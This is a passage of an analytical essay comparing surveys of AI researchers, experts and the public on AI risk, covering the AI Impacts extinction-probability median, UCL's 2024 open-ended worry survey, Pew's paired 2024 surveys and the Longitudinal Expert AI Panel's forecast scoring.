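Another objection is that people who answer 5% may mean something far smaller. Most people rarely have to express tiny probabilities, and asking for a percentage encourages whole-number answers. In the 2023 experiment by Karger and others, the college graduates who gave the very low estimates saw the odds of a few rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A drop as large as theirs, by a factor of nearly a million, would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

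AI Impacts has several replies. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number should enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it's hard to believe that they all meant tiny fractions. People who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably met other small probabilities along the way, gave slightly higher figures. AI Impacts also knows of no other study that found such an extreme effect.

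These replies are a good argument against reading 5% as a slip for one in a million, but they don't show that it is a considered estimate. A person with no number in mind might naturally say 1%, 5% or 10% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The low figures are questionable too, because someone who has just read about lightning deaths will tend to answer on the same scale. Human extinction has no known frequency, unlike lightning strikes, so there is no particular reason why the two should be comparable. The experiment shows that college graduates' answers depend on the form of the question, but it doesn't show which form is better.

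Researchers are more used to numbers, and the question format may sway them less. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random quarter of its next respondents the "1 in X" format, just as it already varies the format for dates. A median of 1 in 25 from that group would refute the objection, but if it were 1 in 100,000, the 5% figure would be very unreliable.

### How much weight the 5% can carry

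About 1,030 respondents to the survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone who ignored the emails would have given less, those respondents would make up nearly 6% of everyone with a working address. This refutes the claim, made for years by people who dismissed the danger, that nobody who actually worked on AI was worried about it. The respondents also far outnumber the dozen or so people whose names Scott Alexander collected in 2015, and they came from a list compiled without regard to their views.

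The true share is very likely much higher than 6%. For it to be that low, every worried researcher would have had to answer while about 90% of the others did not, which is absurd. Even in the pessimistic case, where worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, nearly one researcher in five would be worried. A separate 2022 survey of language researchers by Julian Michael and others also suggests that concern is common, though it asked a different question. It found that 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, although only 327 of the 6,323 people it was aimed at took part.

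The 5% figure is a weak estimate of the danger itself. Allowing for modest non-response bias could lower it to 2% or 3%, and changing the question's wording can double it. Many respondents had barely considered the subject, and none were selected for forecasting skill, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since begun to test. In the tournament run by Karger and colleagues, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, so the choice of experts can change the answer by a factor of about eight. University College London's 2024 survey avoided asking researchers for a probability of extinction.

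A reader who thought the risk was one in a million should probably take it more seriously after learning that so many researchers disagree. Someone who already thought it was between 1% and 20% has learned very little about where in that range it lies.

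## A different question to researchers: University College London, 2024

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for probabilities. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that only 3% named existential risk. This result and the 5% median from the 2023 survey can both be right, because a researcher can give existential catastrophe a 5% probability and still worry most about something else.

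The UCL team took its names from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing). The papers had 165,226 authors. The team picked 99,516 of them at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders between June 20 and July 22, 2024. It offered no payment.

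The UCL list covered a broader group than the one Grace and colleagues invited. The big AI conferences reject most of the papers they receive, while arXiv accepts nearly any competent paper. The list therefore included company researchers who rarely publish in journals, scientists in other fields who use machine learning as a tool, and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, another 20% said it somewhat did, and only 32 people said it didn't at all.

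About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the US, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. China surely has a much larger share of the world's AI authors, and the UK a smaller one. The questionnaire was only in English and came from a London university, which probably explains much of the imbalance.

### One survey, three response rates

Of the people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 of the finished questionnaires and left out the other 1,058 because those respondents hadn't clicked "yes" on the consent form. This gives three response rates:

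- started: 7,595 / 99,516 = 7.6%
- finished: 5,318 / 99,516 = 5.3%
- analysed: 4,260 / 99,516 = 4.3%

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, using a standard definition that counts partly completed questionnaires. In an October 2025 post on the AI Impacts blog defending her own methods, Katja Grace gives the UCL survey's rate as 4% and compares it with 15% for her 2023 survey. Both of her figures are accurate, but the 4% is UCL's strictest count, while the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question.

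A fairer comparison uses the same stage for both surveys. According to a footnote in the AI Impacts post, 14% of the people Grace contacted reached the last question, compared with 5.3% who finished UCL's survey. About 15% of those who looked at Grace's questions left without answering any, according to the post, which implies that roughly 18% opened her survey. The UCL figure is 7.6%, if "started" means the same as "opened". So Grace's response rate was between two and three times UCL's, not nearly four times.

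The two teams also calculated their response rates differently. Grace and colleagues excluded 1,607 addresses that didn't work; including them would have lowered their rate from 15% to 13.8%. UCL counted everyone on its mailing list. A doctoral student who posted a paper in 2020 may well have had a new address by 2024, so UCL's response rate among people who received the email was probably a bit higher than any of the three figures.

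The remaining difference is large but not very surprising, since Grace offered $50 and UCL offered nothing. Dropouts are more of a concern. About 30% of those who started UCL's survey didn't finish it, compared with about 5% for Grace's, so people leaving because they disliked the questions could bias UCL's results more.

Both teams also advertise their size. O’Donovan and colleagues think theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the long-delayed 2024 round of Grace's survey, calls that round the largest conducted at the time, although her 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. (The title goes on to describe researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".)

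### Sorting 3,718 worries

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their greatest worry. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including one for answers that fitted no other category. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

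The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes coding most of the answers and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper gives no figure for how often a second person working independently would have coded the answers the same way.

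Those choices affect the result, because the team split worries about powerful AI between several categories:

| Category | Share of answers | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | We let AI make important decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humanity dies out |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Artificial general intelligence is the most interesting worry |
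| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People lose power as AI becomes more capable |

These add up to 10.4%, about three times the published figure and level with malicious use. The true total must be somewhat lower, because some answers went into more than one of the four categories. The shares in the full table add up to about 137%, so answers often received more than one code. If every answer in the three smaller categories was also in the largest, the total would be just 4.0%, but that is very unlikely. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and according to the paper, nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the four categories in the table overlapped to a similar degree, their total would be between 9% and 10%.

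Not all of those answers were about catastrophe. Someone who worries about a bank using a badly designed system to approve loans could fall under "alignment and control", while someone who worries about terrorists designing a virus with AI would probably fall under "malicious use". Karanam notes that few of the people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant, so there is no way to count those who were worried about an attack like this.

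Karanam also points out that existential risk didn't make the top ten. It missed by 0.6 percentage points, or about 22 people, and its rank depends on how finely the team divided everything else. Merging the four categories would put existential risk near the top, but merging the kinds of misuse would put misuse well ahead again. Under any reasonable grouping, most researchers named something other than losing control of AI or being wiped out by it.

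### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

A researcher can think that there is a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction and still name fake videos as the greatest worry, because fake videos are already here and easy to picture. Similarly, if homeowners were asked what most worried them about their house, many would mention the damp or the roof and few would mention fire, though most of them buy fire insurance. In principle, every one of UCL's respondents could have given 5% if the team had asked for a probability.

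Open questions show what comes to mind, while closed questions show what people will agree to once somebody mentions it. The difference can be large even on familiar subjects. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew researchers asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When the interviewer read out a list that included the economy, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when they had to think of an issue themselves.

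Grace's 2023 survey fits UCL's result. The survey that produced the 5% median also asked how much concern various dangers deserved, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Her respondents could express concern about several dangers at once, while UCL's had to choose.

About 40% of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If UCL's respondents had similar views, only about one in twelve of those giving at least a 10% chance named existential risk as their greatest worry, and at most one in four named anything in the table above. Someone who believed there was a 10% chance that AI would end humanity would probably worry about that more than about fake videos. Some of them may think the danger is decades away, or may worry more about things they can do something about. Many researchers may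 also enter 10% because a form asks for a number, and then give it no further thought. Asking the same people both questions, with the open one first, would help show which explanation is right.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey at the opposite extreme from UCL's. Its 272 experts rated a ready-made list of 24 risks, and they estimated that 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be

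1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

The experts didn't necessarily believe this, since the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several. The threshold for a catastrophe was also far below extinction, with examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Still, someone who saw only this survey would think experts were alarmed about nearly everything, while someone who saw only UCL's might think hardly any feared a catastrophe.

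### Researchers and the British public

The UCL team copied some closed questions from British surveys to compare researchers with the public. In its survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public in the 2023 Office for National Statistics survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite. 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public.

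Most of the public's 57% came from people who thought risks and benefits were about equal, so "outweigh or balance" makes the public sound keener on AI than it was. Another 15% of the public gave neither answer, compared with 4% of researchers. Without them, the shares are 91% of researchers and 67% of the public, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 24.

Leaving out people who said they didn't know also removes the gap between researchers and the public on whether companies should need explicit permission from creators before training AI on their work. In UCL's survey, 47% of academic researchers said yes, compared with 37% of the British public in another survey. A quarter of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. Without those answers, the figure is about 49% for both groups.

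O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparisons too precisely, because the researchers they surveyed came from 92 countries and the public surveys covered only the UK. They found no substantial differences on the major issues between UK-based researchers and the others, so nationality probably explains little of the gap on benefits. The surveys were also about a year apart. A researcher who reads "AI" may think of a medical imaging system, while a member of the public may think of a chatbot. Researchers' careers also depend on AI being useful.

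People can view the balance of AI's risks and benefits favourably and still worry seriously about the risks. In a 2025 study that O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, Luye Bao and two colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated risks and benefits. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Many researchers with that view would presumably have been among UCL's 87%.

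The researchers UCL surveyed and the British public largely agreed on AI's harms. Both groups' top three choices from a list were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

The paper concludes that its results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from a technology are more confident about it. The comparison with the public seems to contradict this, since less than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The idea is more plausible if it applies to people one step away from the research, such as executives and investors, but the team didn't survey them.

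UCL also asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten researchers disagreed and 29% agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have been happy with the present pace rather than wanting AI to slow down. The 51% of the sample who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want rapid development. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with about 1% of those who disagreed that AGI was inevitable. Both differences may arise because people who expect AI to become very powerful have more to hope for and more to fear.

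### The quarrel over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to Grace's survey because it treats researchers as forecasters. They argue that knowing how to train a neural network gives researchers no special insight into the future, and that asking them for the probability of extinction hides their uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. They also mention that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

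The complaint about forecasting is reasonable, and Grace accepts part of it, describing the answers as rough estimates that are probably unreliable. She still thinks they are worth collecting, partly because even bad forecasts can show that some researchers are worried. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to hurry or restrain a technology depends on what they expect it to do. That is true, but it doesn't follow that researchers guess better than historians, engineers or people with a record of accurate forecasts.

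The complaint that Grace's survey hides the diversity of researchers' views is weaker. She and her colleagues published the full spread of answers, which is very wide, and also asked about everyday harms. UCL's question hides some diversity too, because respondents with several serious worries had to pick one.

O'Donovan and colleagues also use their own result in a way that is hard to reconcile with their objection. They call the 3% a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and say that policymakers should work on present harms instead of speculating about future ones. If researchers have no special insight into the future, their failure to mention extinction is no evidence that it is unlikely. It may still be right to concentrate on present harms, but the survey shows only that researchers care about them. Karanam is more careful and says that the answers are valuable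 for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not as predictions.

Grace's criticisms of UCL's survey concern the sample. Besides the response rate, she objects that the team didn't choose its population transparently, excluded 20% of completed surveys, and doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. She was writing about an earlier report of the results, and the 2026 paper addresses some of her objections. The team excluded the surveys for lack of consent, which has no obvious connection with what people worry about. The paper also names the four arXiv categories and the dates. But those categories must have received far more than 43,325 papers in four years, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose among them.

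She is mostly right about non-response. The team sent reminders but, unlike Grace and colleagues, offered no money and didn't compare respondents with non-respondents. It assumed some self-selection but didn't estimate how much. An unpaid survey from a centre for responsible innovation may have appealed most to researchers who already cared about AI's effects on society, though it is hard to say whether they would be more or less likely than their colleagues to mention extinction.

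Fortunately for UCL, its main finding can survive a good deal of bias. Suppose that existential risk was really the greatest worry of 20% of everyone invited. Since the 4.3% whose answers the team analysed named it 3.4% of the time, the rate among everybody else, x, would have to satisfy

0.043 × 3.4% + 0.957 × x = 20%

so x would be 20.7%, about six times the rate among those who answered. A difference that large is hard to believe. The exact ranking of the worries is much less secure, because several categories are within a point of each other.

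Each team's question also favours the result that its critics complain about. When everyone is asked for the probability of extinction, even people who never think about it will give a number. Most people will leave out any given worry if they are asked for only one.

### Doubts about scaling

O'Donovan and colleagues prefer surveys that ask scientists about their own field, and cite one that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

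This is also a forecast, though it is expressed in words instead of percentages. The respondents were predicting what would happen if companies kept making the same kinds of system bigger, which is hardly easier to know than when machines will outperform people. If the objection to treating researchers as forecasters is sound, it applies here too.

The 76% could also include researchers who expected AGI soon, since someone could think one new idea was necessary and expect somebody to find it within five years. That would fit with UCL's finding that 51% thought AGI was inevitable. The two surveys reached different people, though, and UCL didn't define AGI, so its respondents may have had very different systems in mind. The 76% were judging the "current approaches" they knew by early 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, partly because companies have changed how they train it.

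In another question, 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Few people would say they opposed the first option, and a researcher at a company trying to build AGI could sincerely choose it while continuing that work.

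## Experts and the public asked the same questions: Pew, 2024

The Pew Research Center planned its expert and public surveys together, whereas the UCL team had to borrow questions from older surveys to compare AI researchers with the British public. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and put most of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts living in the US between August and October. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

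### Who counted as an expert

No list of American AI experts existed, so Pew built one from the names of everyone who presented or published at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, where researchers present technical papers, to a finance summit in New York and meetings on fairness and government policy. A lawyer or banker who worked with AI and spoke at one of them could qualify. After removing people who seemed to live abroad, Pew had 8,377 names and found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

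The list left out engineers who neither publish nor give talks. Of those who answered, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a company. Students made up 40%, and 18% had spent less than five years on AI.

Pew got very few replies to its first 600 invitations. It then rewrote the email to stress the topic, and offered a $25 gift card after testing the offer on 400 people. The new email may have drawn more replies but also a more opinionated sample, unlike the vague invitation that Grace and colleagues sent. In the end, 12% of the people on the list answered.

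Pew could correct the public sample using census figures for age, sex, race and education. It also weighted by party, religion and even volunteering, presumably because people who volunteer are readier to fill in surveys. No census of AI experts exists, so Pew left their answers unweighted. This matters because male and female experts disagreed. Women made up 21% of the experts who answered, and 36% of them expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of the men. If women are really 10% of American AI experts, the figure for all experts should be

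0.9 × 63 + 0.1 × 36 = 60%

and if they are half, it should be about 50%. Both are far above the public's 17%, so the gap would survive either correction.

McClain and colleagues give a margin of error of 3.1 points for the experts. As with the Yale poll, this margin means little, because Pew emailed everyone it had an address for instead of drawing a random sample. McClain and colleagues also warn that the results represent only the experts who responded, which is more useful than the margin for interpreting the numbers.

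### Why a 3% response rate can be good enough

Of the 5,961 panel members Pew picked for the public survey, 91% answered. But many people had dropped out before that, as Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) explains. Pew recruits its panel mainly by writing to random addresses from a postal list that covers between 90% and 98% of the population. About 11% of the people it approached answered a recruitment survey, 73% of those it then invited agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active in August 2024. The cumulative response rate, which counts the losses at every stage, is

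0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91 = 2.9%

or about 3%.

Most of the 97% of the public who are missing from the survey dropped out before anyone asked them about AI, so the experts' 12% response rate is not necessarily better than the public's 3%. They ignored a letter about joining a panel, or joined and lost interest. People could turn down this particular survey only at the last stage, where 9% of those invited didn't complete it. Most of that 9% never logged on or answered the phone, and just 149 people started the survey but didn't finish.

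We can calculate the largest error that the last stage could have caused. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI. If none of the missing 9% felt that way, the figure for everyone Pew picked would be about 46%, and if they all did, about 55%. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, but 88% of the list is missing, so the figure for the whole list could in principle be anything from 6% to 94%. The true figure is surely far from either extreme, but Pew has no data that would rule them out.

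The earlier stages could still bias the public results. People who stay on a survey panel for years may be more trusting than their neighbours, or more comfortable with computers, and weighting corrects for this only as far as Pew's benchmarks capture it. But Pew started with a nearly complete list of American homes and knows the makeup of the adult population, so it can see many of the ways in which its respondents are unusual, which it can't do for a population nobody has counted.

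### The gaps and the agreements

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 15% | 43% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
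| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| I worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |
| I have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The public and experts agree less about control than it first appears, because 26% of the public weren't sure what they wanted, compared with 4% of experts. Among people who gave a view, 74% of the public and 60% of experts wanted more control. Excluding unsure respondents in the same way, 73% of the public and 67% of experts wanted more regulation, whereas the two groups were nearly tied when everyone was counted.

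Most experts expected fewer cashiers, truck drivers, journalists and factory workers, yet only 39% expected fewer jobs overall. They may think new jobs will replace the lost ones. They could well be right, but that depends on economics as much as on AI.

Among the experts, men were more enthusiastic than women on most questions. For instance, 81% of men and 64% of women expected to benefit personally. One possible reason is that only 27% of the women thought AI's designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. Female experts were still more hopeful about AI's effect on the country than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected it to be positive.

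Experts at universities and companies differed most on whether companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that they would, compared with 39% of experts at companies. University experts were also more likely to want more control over AI in their own lives (61% against 50%).

### Two other paired surveys

The 2025 study by Luye Bao and two colleagues, which found that AI scientists often see both high risks and high benefits, also compared scientists with the public. Its 2,352 scientists came from Web of Science, a database of academic papers. Bao's team wrote only to each paper's corresponding author, the one who handles questions about it, and about 8% answered. They then used a statistical method that sorts people into profiles, so that those in the same profile gave similar ratings of AI's risks and benefits. O’Donovan and colleagues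 give the results:

| Profile | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "positive" means high benefits and low risks, and "sceptical" means the reverse, the profiles add up to about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public seeing high risks, and 62% of scientists and 26% of the public seeing high benefits. So the scientists were about as worried as the public but much more hopeful. Bao (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, the thesis that the article probably grew out of. Pew's results partly fit this conclusion. Experts and the public were equally concerned about biased decisions (55% each) and almost equally concerned about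 inaccurate information, but the public was much more concerned about job losses.

The profiles have some weaknesses as a comparison. Bao, Krause and colleagues had already sorted 2,700 Americans in a similar way in *Whose AI?*. If the later study sorted scientists and the public separately, "high risk" may not mean the same level in both groups. The thesis also dates from July 2022, so the scientists may have answered before ChatGPT came out. The public's views may not have changed much in this respect, since the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026) reports that Americans still see both risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in 2022.

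The other paired survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), asked whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning that they could see, hear or feel pleasure and pain from a point of view of their own. Its respondents, surveyed in May 2024, were 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The researchers came from the list Grace and colleagues had used. The adults came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics.

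Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the later survey's email answered at least one question, compared with 15% in Grace's survey. Both surveys paid $50 and used a vague invitation. The later survey's response rate may have been lower because it took about twice as long, or because some researchers were tired of surveys after Grace's had reached the same people months before.

Researchers and the public made similar forecasts. When asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, both groups gave a median of 2050. Among respondents asked about fixed dates instead, the median probability of such AI by 2100 was 70% for researchers and 60% for the public, although the public thought it more likely than researchers did that such AI would never exist.

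The public and researchers disagreed more about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems now, compared with 41% of researchers.

The matching forecasts don't show that the public forecasts AI as well as researchers do. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine has experiences, so AI researchers have little relevant knowledge that the public lacks. As Dreksler and colleagues warn, many respondents may have barely thought about the subject before, so some of the matching forecasts could come from people with no real opinion. Prolific's members do paid tasks online and may be closer in outlook to researchers than Pew's public sample was.

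### Why experts are more positive

Experts may be more optimistic about AI than the public because they know more about it. Pew's questions about particular occupations give this some support, because the experts weren't more optimistic about all of them. A smaller share of experts than of the public expected fewer jobs for teachers (31% against 43%), but a larger share expected fewer for lawyers (38% against 23%) and truck drivers (62% against 33%). General enthusiasm for AI would have moved all three answers in the same direction. The experts had a specific reason to worry about truck drivers, since 51% thought AI could already drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of the public.

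Greater familiarity hasn't made the public more positive about AI. The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 40% in August 2024, while concern about AI grew. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that views of AI scientists didn't significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, while AI became more common in daily life. Even among people who had tried a chatbot, 61% of experts found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public.

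People can read about AI or use a chatbot without understanding how it works. In their review of public opinion, Dreksler and colleagues note that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, but can be more worried about certain risks. The optimism may arise because enthusiasts learn more about AI. A randomised course, like the one suggested for machine-learning students, could show whether learning how AI works makes the public more positive.

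Experts also have a stake in AI's success. If this explained most of the difference between experts and the public, we might expect company employees to be much more positive than academics, but 63% of experts in companies and 55% of those in universities expected a positive effect on the country. An eight-point gap between groups of this size is only just larger than chance would produce. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also cite earlier studies of nanotechnology and synthetic biology in which the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did, so the pattern isn't unique to AI.

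University researchers have a stake as well, since they need grants and many could move to a company for more money. A comparison with computer scientists in other fields, such as databases, would be more useful. They understand much of the technology but would lose less if AI proved disappointing.

Income and education could matter too, because 86% of the experts had a postgraduate qualification, and people with secure, well-paid jobs have less to fear from change. Pew's published tables divide the public by sex, age and race, but not by education or income. Race shows how such a comparison would work. Half of the experts were Asian, and Asian Americans were more positive about AI than other Americans. If the public had the same mix of Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people as the experts, the share expecting a positive effect would be

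(0.50 × 31 + 0.32 × 15 + 0.05 × 19 + 0.02 × 15) / 0.89 = 24%

instead of 17%. (The four groups add up to 89% of the experts, so the total has to be divided by 0.89.) That still leaves a gap of 32 points. Pew's 5,410 adults surely include several hundred with postgraduate degrees, so it could run the same calculation for education without a new survey. Doctors or dentists would be a good comparison for income, since most of them are well paid but don't work on AI.

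Perhaps the two groups understand "AI" differently. When Pew asked the experts how often Americans interact with AI, 79% said at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did so themselves. This fits Zhang and Dafoe's finding that many people don't recognise the AI in everyday products. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she avoids jargon in survey questions. Plain wording makes a question easier to answer, but it leaves each respondent to decide what "AI" covers.

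Narrowing the subject doesn't necessarily shrink the gap. On medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected a positive effect, a 40-point gap, almost the same as for the country as a whole. But "medical care" is still broad. Describing one system, such as a program that checks X-rays for tumours, to everybody would be a fairer test of whether different meanings explain the gap.

The last possibility is that the two groups want different things. The survey on subjective experience offers some evidence for this, because the groups made similar forecasts but had quite different views on whether to build such systems. However, the public was also more likely to think that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI (59% against 46%), which could explain some of the difference. A survey could separate values from forecasts by telling everyone to assume the same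 outcome, for example that AI will raise incomes by a fifth but put one worker in ten out of a job, and then asking whether they would accept it.

### Gaps that don't show a mistake

While 74% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, only 22% said the same about making them happier. Someone who cares more about happiness than output could share most experts' views on both questions and still be more concerned than excited about AI.

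Apart from productivity, the widest gap in the table is on personal benefit. An AI engineer who expects a pay rise and a call-centre worker who expects to lose her job can both be right, because each is answering about their own life. The experts' 76% is therefore no reason for the public to be more hopeful.

The answers about the country are harder to explain, because both groups were judging the same place. But they may have different ideas of what makes an effect "positive". If everyone starts with the same income, and AI doubles it for one person in ten and cuts it by 2% for everyone else, average income rises by about 8% but nine people in ten are poorer. An expert who looks at the average and a voter who looks at her neighbours would disagree about whether this was good for the country, even though neither has the facts wrong.

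By contrast, the forecast about whether AI will lead to fewer truck-driving jobs can be checked in 2044, and many people in one group or the other will turn out to have been wrong.

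## Scoring the forecasts: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Governments deciding what to do about AI can't wait until 2044 to learn who was right about truck drivers, but they could look at who has been right about questions settled within a few months or years. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant. Tetlock went on to collect and score forecasts, and he is now one of the researchers behind the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which does the same with forecasts about AI.

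The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament between specialists and superforecasters, started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The respondents included 339 experts (119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

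The institute wanted the sort of experts that policymakers consult, so it listed much-cited authors, staff of leading AI companies and think tanks, and economists who study technology. Of the 4,013 people on its main lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The other 59 experts presumably joined through recommendations or *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results.

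Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. Experts get about $167 per survey and spent a median of 44 minutes on each, almost three times as long as respondents spent on Grace's survey. Superforecasters get half as much money per survey and spent twice as long as the experts.

### How to score a forecast

The institute tells respondents in advance how it will settle each question. For example, respondents predicted how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. To settle that question, the institute will use the score reported by the research group Epoch AI, or ask at least three outside experts if there is no reliable score.

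For a yes-or-no question, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 70%, and it happens. The first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it hadn't happened, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

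Squaring the error gives people a reason to be honest. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A person who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying so and 0.30 from claiming to be certain. Without the squaring, those figures would be 0.42 and 0.30, and exaggerating would pay. The institute awards accuracy prizes using rules with this property.

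A single question shows very little about who forecasts better. If the chance in the example really was 20%, the person who said 70% would still get the better score one time in five. Luck would matter less over many unrelated questions like this one, where that person would average 0.41 and the other 0.16. But questions about AI are closely related. One better training method can raise scores in maths and coding and bring in more customers, so someone who expected fast progress may get the better score on 20 questions for a single reason.

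### What the panel expected, and how that changed

In the first three surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 and to help with 18% of American working hours by then. The public's medians were 50% and 10%. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, though a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and a quarter less than 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous maths problems, of which people had solved one.

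The institute repeated an early question in a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. The question asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture. These are the averages for people who answered both times:

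| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

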